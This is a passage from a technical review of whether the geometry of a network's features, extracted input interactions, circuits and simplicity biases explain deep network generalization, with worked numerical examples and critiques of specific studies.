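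Effective depth is the best reply to the first objection because it uses only training images and still distinguishes networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly random ones. The experiments don't show whether it can rank networks all trained on correct labels, which is the more useful test.

### Margins in collapsed networks

Another defense of collapse uses margins to explain why test accuracy often keeps rising after a network has fitted all its training data. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, prove that the margin keeps growing as the loss approaches zero. The margin is the smallest difference between the score of the right class and that of any other class. They also derive a bound on the test error that improves as margins grow, so further training can help even when no training errors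 remain.

Differences in scores, unlike distances in feature space, also grow when the last layer's weights grow, so some of the improvement in the bound may come from larger weights rather than better-separated features.

Gao's team also found that networks with the same collapsed shape can differ in test accuracy. They fixed the last layer's weights in the equally spaced arrangement, then trained each network ten times. Between runs they either rotated the whole arrangement or reassigned the classes to different directions. Every run reached 100% training accuracy and the collapsed shape, but test accuracy varied considerably. This happened with three types of network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

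Gao and colleagues suggest that some arrangements suit the data better, for example by letting cats lie closer to dogs than to vehicles. But the variation may simply be chance. They kept the starting weights the same, so rotating the arrangement changed how those weights fitted the last layer, much as choosing new starting weights would. Ten runs that differed only in their starting weights would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Either way, knowing that a network has collapsed isn't enough to predict its test accuracy.

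### How far features move

The second objection is that most measures of how much a network's features change during training failed the shuffled-label test in the experiments by Göring and colleagues.

They first tested how much learned features help by comparing each network with a model that keeps the network's gradient features from before training and learns only how to weight them. In one artificial task, each input was a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer was a sum of eight products that involved only eight of the numbers. With more than about 1,000 training examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude smaller than the comparison model's. On CIFAR-10, the comparison model did about as well as the network until there were about 10,000 training images, so learning new features brought little benefit below that number.

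Göring's team first tested the difference between a network's gradient features before and after training. On CIFAR-10, this measure didn't distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On the artificial task it seemed to work, because it began to rise at about 3,000 examples with true labels but didn't rise with shuffled ones. But this distinction depended on the arbitrary scale of the network's output, and it disappeared when the team increased that scale. This is probably because a network with a magnified output can reach the right answers with much smaller changes to its weights, so its features don't have to change as much.

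The second measure is the number of main directions in the last layer needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output. A low number resembles neural collapse. This measure failed on both tasks, so a network that memorizes can apparently organize its features around its stored answers with as few main directions as one that generalizes.

A third measure scores each feature from 0 to 1 by how fully it has a direction to itself. Researchers would expect a network that has learned the task to give a few important features their own directions and leave the rest with scores near 0. On the artificial task, the first layer showed this pattern with true labels and plenty of data, but not with shuffled labels. The result was reversed in the last layer, where, with 20,000 examples, the network trained on shuffled labels showed the expected pattern and the features of the one trained on true labels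 were spread more diffusely.

| Training examples | Test loss, true labels | Test loss, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000002 | 6.4 |

With 100 examples, the two networks had much the same pattern despite their different losses. With 20,000 examples, the network with the tidier last layer had learned nothing useful, while the other had learned the task almost perfectly.

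Göring's team found one version of the second measure that works. They counted the directions needed to reproduce the correct answers instead of the network's own output. On the artificial task, this count followed the test error closely as the training set grew. The shape of the features therefore does matter when researchers compare it with the right target. But this requires knowing the correct answers for new inputs, which is the same difficulty as with test collapse.

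Learning features can also make a network generalize worse. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022), Leonardo Petrini and others found that fully connected networks classified images less accurately when they learned features than when their features stayed nearly fixed. Petrini's team attributes this to the networks relying on too few features, which makes their output change too abruptly when an image is slightly deformed. Learning features helped networks designed for images. How far features move is therefore a poor guide to generalization, even when all the labels are correct.

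### Variance and importance

The third objection is that effective dimension is calculated entirely from variances, but the features with the most variance aren't necessarily the most important.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists, with a linear classification as the last step for each. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard answer for only about 5%.

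A simplified example shows how the participation ratio can mislead. Suppose the answer to an easy question moves a feature vector 3 units left or right, and the answer to a hard question moves it 1 unit up or down. The variances are 9 and 1, so the participation ratio is 10² / 82, or 1.22. If the network stopped encoding the hard answer, the ratio would fall only to 1, but accuracy on the hard question would fall from 100% to 50%.

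The same imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. A common method, representational similarity analysis, measures the distances between feature vectors for many pairs of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two sets of distances. In the simplified example, two random inputs are equally likely to share both answers, differ only on the hard one, differ only on the easy one, or differ on both.

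| Network trained on | Same answers | Hard differs | Easy differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Easy question only | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Hard question only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

These are squared distances. The network trained on both questions has a correlation of 0.99 with the easy-only network and 0.11 with the hard-only network, though it answers both questions equally well. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They also found that networks trained on several hard questions could look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy questions about the same entries. A researcher relying on this method would wrongly conclude that the networks with the most similar features compute the most similar functions.

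Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy answer first, and that answer's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard question first, the imbalance narrowed but didn't disappear. A second cause is that a network can compute a hard answer in several ways, each of which leaves different intermediate results in the features. For example, to check whether exactly one of two entries is 1, a network can compute "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". When Lampinen's team taught the hard question first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant entries, the imbalance vanished.

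They found similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, although some combinations of network, training method and task reversed them. The 2025 paper adds a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. The intermediate values look meaningless even though the decrypted answer is right. This proves that a system can compute something reliably without any visible sign of it in its internal patterns, though no one suggests that trained networks work this way.

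This objection counts heavily against effective dimension and any method that keeps only the directions of greatest variance. It counts less against margins and manifold capacity, which depend on whether a boundary can separate the classes. A boundary for the hard question can ignore the easy direction, however much variance that direction has. Variance might still matter when inputs are noisy, because a disturbance of 2 units could reverse the hard answer in the example but not the easy one.

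### Why high and low dimension both go with success

The fourth objection is that studies disagree about the direction of the effect.

| Study | Task | Measure in the last hidden layer | Better networks had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | ImageNet pictures | Intrinsic dimension | Lower values |
| Yadav | ImageNet pictures | Participation ratio | Higher values |
| Yadav | Classifying sentences | Participation ratio | Lower values |
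| Dong and colleagues | Controlling robots | Intrinsic dimension | Higher values up to the dimension of the targets, then lower ones if data were scarce or noisy |

The geometric view is hard to refute if both high and low values can count as evidence for it. Its defenders need to say in advance which sign they expect, and they might be able to do so using three differences between the studies.

One difference is the measure. The participation ratio of all classes together, a measure of effective dimension, combines the spread between classes with the spread within them. It can fall when each class becomes tighter and rise when the classes become more evenly spaced, though both are improvements. Suppose ten classes are equally spaced, with a variance of 1 between them in each of nine directions, and each class has a variance of 0.1 in each of 100 directions, including those nine. The ratio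 is about 31. If training shrinks the variance within classes to 0.01, the ratio falls to about 11. Now suppose another network has negligible variance within classes but separates them mostly along one direction, with a variance of 9 there and 0.25 in each of the other eight. Its ratio is about 1.5, and spacing the classes evenly would raise it to 9.

The layer also matters. In Yadav's comparison of image networks, high dimension in the early layers and strong compression in the later ones were both associated with success. Galanti and colleagues likewise found their signal in the middle layers, when the last layer provided no further information.

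The third difference is whether researchers measure training images or test images. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from the experiment by Hui and colleagues with different amounts of data. Compactness measured on test images went with better generalization, while compactness measured on training images went with worse generalization. A study of only the test images would therefore have reported the opposite correlation from a study of only the training images.

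These differences could explain most of the disagreement, but so far the explanation has only been fitted to results that were already known. A proper test would use one set of networks and measure the dimension of each class and of all classes together, at several layers, on both training and test images. If the geometric view is right, its defenders should be able to predict in each case, before seeing the results, whether higher dimension goes with better or worse generalization.

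### Decision boundaries around the pictures themselves

Other researchers study the decision boundary in the space of pictures rather than the space of feature vectors. Each picture is a point in this space, with one coordinate for every pixel value. If simple boundaries generalize better, a network that generalizes well should have less boundary area near its training pictures, because a smooth surface has less area than a crumpled one.

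Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, tested this idea by drawing 100,000 random points near the training pictures and estimating how many lay within a tiny distance of the decision boundary. They trained ten networks at each of six rates of dropout, which randomly switches off features during training. In convolutional networks, the amount of nearby boundary was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with one training algorithm, for example, the minimum was at a rate of 0.3 and the best accuracy at about 0.4.

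A second measure weakens this result. It is the amount of boundary surface around points where a straight line between two pictures of different classes crosses from one class to another. It mostly rose with the dropout rate, even while accuracy was improving. In fully connected networks, the two measures behaved differently from task to task. Burfitt and colleagues report that the best accuracy in these networks always coincided with a turning point in one measure or the other. Such a match isn't hard to find when either curve can supply it and both peaks and troughs count.

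Their experiments also varied only dropout, which may improve accuracy and smooth the boundary in separate ways. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made a bigger change by comparing ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures altered to fool it. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. Then they searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions.

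The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.25% of test pictures correctly, compared with 90.83% for the adversarially trained network, but its boundaries were far closer to the pictures. When Paiton's team altered the pictures by a length of 0.25 in the worst direction they found, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 1.91%, while the adversarially trained network still got 79.93% right. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each color value by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even in the tenth direction, the same length reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 10.48% and had no effect on the adversarially trained network's. The ordinary network's boundary is therefore close to the pictures in many directions, not just a few.

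Adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter and changed which classes lay nearby. For eight of the ten classes, the neighboring wrong answers became more varied. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the distance and curvature of boundaries much more than the type of network or its test accuracy does. They compared only two training methods. They also measured only pictures that the networks had classified correctly, so their results can't show why a network gets particular pictures wrong.

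Adversarial training comes close to the intervention needed to test the geometric view, because it deliberately pushes the boundary away from the training pictures. It did so in this experiment, and accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell by more than four points. However, adversarial training also gives the network a harder task, and wider margins might have helped without that added difficulty. Distances between pictures also differ from distances in feature space, so a network could have wide margins among its features and still be easy to fool with tiny changes to a picture. The experiment shows that distance from the boundary explains how well a network withstands small disturbances, but it does not support the idea that the same distance explains ordinary test accuracy.

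## Whether the extracted patterns are what the network computes

Researchers who extract interactions or circuits say they have found the patterns a network uses. If they are right, they can explain generalization by identifying which patterns carry over to new inputs. But some of the patterns may come from the extraction method rather than the network, and for interactions, the first reason to suspect this is mathematical.

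### An identity that holds for any function

The exact match between a network's scores and its interactions follows from algebra, so it holds for any set of scores, including those of an untrained network. Suppose we invent four scores for an input with two parts: 3 when both are masked, −1 when only the first is visible, 7 when only the second is visible, and 2 when both are visible. The effects are −4 for the first part, 4 for the second and −1 for the pair. Adding them to the score with both parts masked gives 3 − 4 + 4 − 1 = 2, the score with both visible.

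The exact match gives no reason to treat interactions as patterns in a language model's internal logic, because our invented scores also match and reflect no such logic. Qin and colleagues nevertheless offer it as a theoretical reason. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang recognized this problem and looked for other evidence. They argued that if interactions are real patterns, a few should be enough to explain the network's output on each input. The same interactions should also recur in other inputs of the same class and in other networks trained for the same task, and each should push consistently toward or away from a class.

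### What sparsity shows

Sparsity does distinguish trained networks from random tables. In the language models studied by Ren, Gao and colleagues, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 AND effects exceeded 5% of the strongest one. If the scores had been independent random numbers, roughly 650 would have. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues pooled the interactions from 20 randomly chosen inputs to language models and also found them concentrated in a few strong effects.

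However, a short list of effects isn't necessarily a list of rules. Suppose a network's score is the square of the number of visible parts. With ten parts, this score has ten first-order effects of 1 and 45 second-order effects of 2. That makes 55 salient interactions, within the range of 20 to 80 that Li and Zhang found using the same 5% threshold. Yet this network only accumulates evidence, with each part counting for more when others are visible, without checking for any particular combination of parts.

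The group's own explanation of sparsity also suggests that sparsity reveals little about a network's internal workings. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute it to the task, which requires smooth behavior on partly hidden inputs, rather than to the architecture or to sparse weights or features. If they are right, sparsity describes how a score responds to masking, and networks that work in very different ways should all show it.

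### What transfer shows

Li and Zhang tested transfer on small networks that classified rows of tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. For a given class, a dictionary of 30 to 100 frequent interactions usually covered at least 60–80% of the salient ones in an example. On average, an interaction had the same sign in over 80% of the examples where it was salient. The share of one network's salient interactions that a second network also had rose from about 50% to 95% as they raised the first network's threshold from 5% to 30% of its strongest interaction. Randomly chosen interactions usually overlapped by less than 5%.

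The comparison with random interactions makes this result look stronger than it is. The squared score would pass the same test perfectly, because its 55 interactions are the same for every input. Salient interactions in real networks also tend to be low-order, and there are few low-order sets. Suppose two networks each have 40 salient interactions among ten parts. If the interactions are drawn at random from all 1,024 sets, about 4% will match, but if they are drawn from the 55 sets of orders 1 and 2, about 73% will. A fairer comparison would use random interactions of the same orders as the real ones.

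Li and Zhang got more convincing evidence by changing what the networks had to learn and finding that the interactions changed as one would expect. When they gave some training examples random labels or added noise to the inputs, fewer interactions transferred and their signs became less consistent. They also colored every bird blue and every background red, so that a single patch was enough to give the answer. Networks trained on these pictures relied much less on interactions among several patches.

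Some later comparisons between networks favor agreement by design. Chen and colleagues look for shared interactions by analyzing several networks together. For each set of parts, their method heavily penalizes only the largest effect in any of the networks, so once one network has an interaction, the others can have it too with little added penalty. They found more overlap this way than with the older method, as they designed the method to do. They could measure how much agreement the method itself creates by pairing a normally trained network with one trained on random labels.

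### The baseline and unnatural inputs

The choice of baseline value can hide a pattern completely. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Li and Zhang masked pixels by setting them to zero, which is black, the color of the background. Masking a black patch this way changes nothing, so every AND interaction that includes the patch is exactly zero. A network may rely heavily on the gap on the left side of a 3 to distinguish it from an 8, but the analysis would show no effect from that gap. A gray baseline could reveal the effect.

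Masking also creates inputs unlike any in the network's training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) blacked out 75 patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures. Regardless of the order in which the patches were removed, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward classes unrelated to what was still visible, such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle". A vision transformer can leave patches out instead of painting over them. In the examples shown, its prediction either stayed the same or changed to another reasonable one.

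This could distort interactions. Suppose a network recognizes a cow only by its head, which adds 4 to the score. Blacking out one or more parts of the picture makes it look a little like a crossword and lowers the score by a total of 1. With two parts, head and sky, the scores are 4 when both are visible, 3 for the head alone, −1 for the sky alone, and −1 for neither. The AND effect of the pair is 4 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the analysis finds an interaction between head and sky, although the network doesn't use the sky to recognize the cow. With ten parts, the same penalty would appear as an AND interaction of order 10, the kind that researchers associate with overfitting.

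According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), every remedy has a drawback. Researchers can fill the gaps with realistic content, but the second model that generates it may add errors. They can retrain the network on masked inputs, but this takes a lot of computation, is impossible for models that a company offers only through an online interface, and produces a different network from the one they set out to explain. Zhang, Ren and Lou avoid black squares by masking activations in an early layer, though no real picture may be able to produce the resulting activations. Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that partly hidden objects are common in real life, so a well-trained network should cope with them. Their point is more convincing for a cow partly hidden by a fence than for an image that shows only scattered squares of the cow.

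### Selected parts and thresholds

An explanation in terms of ten parts can hide most of the complexity of an input. Zhang, Ren and Lou mask ten of an image's 25 blocks and leave the other 15 visible. The AND effect for any set drawn from the ten is then the sum of 32,768 effects in an analysis of all 25, one for each combination of the 15 visible blocks. These effects can cancel, so the sum can be near zero even if many of them are large. We therefore can't infer much about the number of salient interactions among 25 blocks from a count of 50 among ten.

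They also tested the conditions for sparsity on a different division of the image, merging all 25 blocks into 13 larger parts. Their finding that most images meet the conditions therefore doesn't carry over directly to the ten blocks whose interactions they counted.

The threshold for counting an interaction as salient seems to be less of a problem when researchers compare whole models. Qin and colleagues ranked language models by how much their interactions changed when a prompt was reworded. They repeated the ranking with 16 thresholds, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.99. But the ranking can be stable even if individual interactions aren't, and the same study gives reasons to doubt that individual interactions are stable.

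### Interactions that change while the answer stays the same

Qin and colleagues gave language models the same multiple-choice question in slightly different formats, for example with "Answers" changed to "ANSWERS". They counted an interaction as unstable if its sign reversed or its size changed by more than a factor of two. In their case studies, 60–80% of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. When the answer changed, about half of the interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% were stable.

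They also scored 50 models on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (a complete reversal of every salient effect). The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An effect that grows from 1 to 4.5 would score about 1.27, so a trivial change of format altered the typical interaction a great deal even in the most stable model.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is unstable in ways their answers don't show. But the instability could come from the extraction method instead. Chen and colleagues extracted two very different lists of interactions from one network and one sentence, because scores can be divided between AND and OR interactions in different ways. Qin and colleagues' study lacks a control that repeatedly extracts interactions from the same model with the same prompt. If those interactions changed nearly as much as they do between formats,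 most of the measured instability would come from the extraction rather than the models. However, the models' answers agreed less across formats where the interaction score was higher, so the score isn't merely noise.

### Finding interactions among hundreds of parts

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Barbara developed *SPEX*, which finds interactions in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. It uses parity terms, based on odd or even numbers of masked parts, instead of AND effects, which can magnify small errors in the scores. The method has three steps:

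1. It runs the network on masks chosen so that the parity terms fall into 256 groups and only the total of each group is visible. If few terms are strong, many groups will contain just one strong term.
2. It repeats the runs with certain parts switched between visible and masked. Each switch reverses the sign of some terms, depending on which parts they include. The pattern of signs identifies the strong term in a group, and an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, recovers it despite interference from weak terms.
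3. It subtracts the terms it has found and searches again.

This takes about 20,000 runs for 100 parts, while trying every mask would take about 10³⁰. Kang and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each part a single number. For one question with 128 sentences of source text, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

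*ProxySPEX*, from the same researchers, needs about a tenth as many runs. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the network's scores and then reads the interactions off the trees. This works because strong terms tend to be nested. If a term with three parts is strong, the terms with two of those parts usually are too. In two tasks, over 80% of the terms that this pattern predicts were among the strongest. We should also expect nesting if a few AND rules produce the scores, since an AND of three parts becomes a sum of parity terms, one for each subset of the three. The result is therefore compatible with the AND-OR description, though other kinds of rule can also produce nesting.

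The accuracy figures apply mainly to heavily damaged text. The tests mask each word with a probability of one half, so a review of 300 words almost never keeps more than 200. A list of terms could predict these scores well and still miss something that matters only when the text is nearly complete. Inputs with ten parts have the same problem, since only 11 of their 1,024 versions have at least nine parts visible. To partly address this, the Berkeley researchers also started from the full text and removed the parts that each method considered most influential. Removing the parts chosen by *ProxySPEX* changed the output more than removing those chosen by a method that ignores interactions.

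This work provides independent support for sparsity, even with hundreds of parts. It doesn't test whether low-order interactions generalize better than high-order ones or whether high-order interactions cause overfitting. Almost all the evidence for those claims comes from Quanshi Zhang's group, and apparently no one has independently replicated it yet. Qin and colleagues found that low-order interactions change least between prompt formats, but stability under reformatting isn't the same as generalization. Their corresponding author, Wen Shen, shares a name with a coauthor of the sparsity proof by Ren, Gao and colleagues, so the two groups may not be fully independent.

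### Behavior and mechanism

Even a perfectly stable set of interactions would describe only how a network's output depends on its input. Suppose two networks give a score of 1 if exactly one of two parts is visible and 0 otherwise. Both networks have AND effects of 1 for each part and −2 for the pair, however they compute the score. A lookup table with the same four scores would also have these effects.

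Conversely, two networks may agree about every real photograph yet respond differently to gray squares, which gives them different interactions. Interactions can therefore miss internal differences between networks but pick up differences in behavior that never matter in practice.

Zhang, Ren and Lou argue that interactions may be more fundamental than circuits because they belong to the whole network. In their view, the same interactions recur in different networks, while individual neurons don't. But networks trained well on the same task give similar outputs, and networks with identical outputs on all masked inputs must share every interaction. Shared interactions are therefore useful evidence that networks behave similarly, including on partial inputs, but not that they represent anything in the same way. Neurons are also harder to compare, because an image patch is the same for both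 networks, while a neuron in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

It is easier to defend their more modest claim that interactions are one possible projection of a network's patterns and not fully equivalent to the function it computes. *ProxySPEX* similarly separates the question of which combinations of inputs matter from the question of how the model computes with them, and treats the first as preparation for the second.

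Interactions can describe a network's mechanism more directly if researchers mask parts of the network instead of parts of the input. *ProxySPEX* masks attention heads, the components that move information between words, in Llama-3.1-8B. It set the outputs of some heads to zero, measured the model's accuracy on history questions, and extracted interactions between heads. When these interactions were used to choose which heads to remove, the remaining model was more accurate than one pruned by a method that ignored interactions. The results show which heads depend on one another, but not what those heads compute.

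A description of a network's behavior can be enough to show that a pattern recurs on new inputs, but it can't explain why the pattern should hold for inputs nobody has tested. The circuit for modular addition does explain this, because the formulas it uses are true for every pair of numbers.

### More than one circuit for the same task

Networks can also learn different circuits for the same task, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Some networks use the clock method, which multiplies cosines and sines to add two angles. Others use the pizza method, which starts by averaging the positions of the two numbers on a circle.

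On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2 o'clock, and its midpoint lies at 30 degrees, directly across the center. The midpoint of every pair with this sum falls on the same line through the center. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, as if the clock face were cut into slices, so it doesn't need the multiplication. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line. The network then has to rely on other circles, where the two numbers aren't opposite.

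Small changes in the training settings or starting weights could determine which method a network learned, and some networks used several methods in parallel. So an explanation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers. Circuit analysis can still distinguish the pizza and clock methods, because only a pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the different circuits are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same pattern therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

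A single network can also have several valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tested two common strategies for explaining a network. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior and then interprets it. The second starts with a possible algorithm and looks for it in the network's activations.

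Neither strategy produced a unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations. This is worse than the clock and pizza result, because passing the usual tests doesn't establish which algorithm a particular network runs. Larger networks have many more candidate explanations, though their richer behavior may also rule more of them out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict and control a network. Researchers who want to know what the network computes may need stricter tests.

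For large models, the more immediate difficulty is finding even one complete explanation. Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain networks fully, which had proved difficult, and toward safety work that could bring results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The complete circuits known for small arithmetic networks remain valid, but researchers who want to explain why a large language model generalizes will probably have to work with partial accounts for now.

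## Whether simple patterns are the ones that generalize

According to Quanshi Zhang's group, interactions among a few parts of an input usually carry over to new data, while interactions among many parts often don't. Other researchers have found, without using interactions, that training favors simple functions. This finding only partly supports the group's claim, because a preference for simple patterns helps on new data only if the true patterns are simple too.

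### A preference for low degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied functions whose inputs are each 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, known as its Fourier-Walsh transform:

f(x) = Σ f̂(T) · χ_T(x).

The sum runs over all sets T of inputs, χ_T(x) is the product of the inputs in T, and f̂(T) is the weight of that product. The degree of the function is the number of inputs in the largest product with a nonzero weight. For example, the majority vote of three people is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has degree 3.

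Abbe and colleagues left certain combinations of inputs out of the training data and then tested networks on them. Suppose the target is the majority vote of three voters, and the first two never both vote −1 during training. The function ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) then matches the majority on every training example, although it has only degree 2. If the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes 1, the majority is −1, but this function gives 1.

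The training data doesn't favor one function over the other. Yet transformers came very close to the lowest-degree function that fit the data, as did random features models, which train only the output weights and leave the hidden weights random. In one task with 15 inputs, the right answer was the product of two of them, but those two were never both −1 in training. The models learned the sum of the two inputs minus 1, which gives −3 instead of the correct 1 when both are −1.

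For random features models, Abbe and colleagues proved that this must happen when there are many inputs and hidden units. Random hidden units correlate only weakly with high-degree products, so a model needs large output weights to build one. For a product of degree k on d inputs, the squared size of these weights must grow at least in proportion to d^k. With 15 inputs, that is 15, 225 and 3,375 for degrees 1, 2 and 3, up to a constant. Training that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, so it uses a high-degree product only if no lower-degree one fits. This is a soft inductive bias of the kind Wilson described, but it follows from the model and doesn't have to be added to the loss. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) had earlier proposed that networks learn low-degree products first, and proved it for simple linear models.

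The bias varies with the network's design. Ordinary fully connected networks learned a mixture of the low-degree and higher-degree solutions, and large learning rates could increase the higher-degree share. In one task, a transformer gave the higher-degree term a weight of 0.55. Each position in this transformer could use only earlier positions, and the network had no other information about position. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the bias depends especially on the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its total input. It concludes that the bias works very well on average but isn't best for every task.

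### A preference for low sensitivity

Researchers studying transformers often measure a rule's simplicity by its average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all possible inputs. For ten bits, a rule that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Parity, which outputs whether the number of ones is odd or even, has an average sensitivity of 10 because flipping any bit changes the answer.

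*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. With random weights, transformers were more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. The researchers then trained both types on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both became more sensitive during training, but the transformers reached zero training error with much lower sensitivity. When the true rule depended on only a few bits and 10% of the labels were wrong, transformers generalized almost perfectly and LSTMs overfitted badly. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* extends the comparison to vision and language tasks, where transformers were also less sensitive than several other types of network.

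*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) connects sensitivity to both degree and flatness. For answers of 1 and −1, average sensitivity equals Σ f̂(T)² · |T|, where |T| is the number of inputs in T, so it is high when products of many inputs have large weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only at a very sharp minimum. They also trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labeled by a random function. The transformers' answers for all 1,024 strings were less sensitive than the random function, and networks trained to reproduce those answers reached flatter minima than networks trained on the random function's answers.

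*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about transformers with random weights. If the input is long enough, there are almost surely some strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so random weights almost never compute it. A randomly chosen function has such a string only about 63% of the time, so the prevalence of these functions doesn't fully explain the result. But the theorem also rules out copying the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths, so it is a poor guide to what they can learn from inputs of ordinary length.

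These results support the interaction account less than they might seem to, because a pattern can have low sensitivity and high order. The rule "all ten bits are 1" is an AND interaction of order 10, the highest possible, but its average sensitivity is only 0.02, because most strings contain at least two zeros and flipping one bit of such a string doesn't change the output. Copying the first bit has order 1 and about fifty times the sensitivity. So a preference for low sensitivity would not, by itself, keep a transformer from learning high-order AND interactions.

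### Parity as a counterexample

Order and degree are more closely related. With bits written as 0 or 1, a product of bits is an AND, because it is 1 only when all of them are 1. We can convert a sum of ANDs into a Fourier-Walsh sum by replacing each bit b with (1 − x)/2. This doesn't change how many inputs the largest product contains, so the highest order equals the degree. But it can greatly change the number of terms and the weight on the smaller ones.

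The parity of three bits gives a score of 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. We treat a 1 as a visible part and a 0 as a masked part. Each single bit has an AND effect of 1. Each pair has an effect of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, because two ones give a score of 0. The three bits together have an effect of 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4.

| Number of ones | Score | Sum of AND effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
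| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 4 |

That makes seven AND effects, and the strongest has the highest order. If we write the inputs and the answer as 1 and −1 instead, the rule is x₁x₂x₃, a single Fourier-Walsh term. Both descriptions are exact for every input. As with the parity terms in *SPEX*, whether the rule looks simple depends on the description, but its degree is high in both.

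With ten bits, the effects double in size with each order and reach −512 at order 10. The total strength at each order, which is the effect size multiplied by the number of sets, peaks at order 7 and is small at both ends. This is roughly the spindle shape that Cheng and colleagues associate with interactions that don't generalize, even though the parity rule is right for every string. Comparing two networks would be a better test, because if both had learned parity, they would share all 1,023 effects, and the agreement score would count every one as generalizable. Order is only an indirect sign of whether a pattern will recur on new data.

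Parity also violates the monotonicity condition in the sparsity proofs, since the average score alternates between 0 and 1 as more bits become visible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that parity isn't typical of classification because it involves no inference patterns. Parity does have a pattern, but writing it with ANDs takes many terms. Ren, Zhang and colleagues also defend the assumption that extremely high-order interactions have no effect, because these usually represent overfitted patterns that real applications don't need. This is reasonable for photographs, where a cow is still recognizable with half of it hidden, but less convincing for arithmetic, logic or computer code, where changing one symbol can reverse the answer.

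Modular addition also requires every input. If one of two numbers is hidden, all 113 answers remain equally likely, so neither number alone helps predict the answer. This interaction is only of order 2, but adding ten numbers modulo 113 would involve an interaction of order 10, even though the same method of adding angles would still work.

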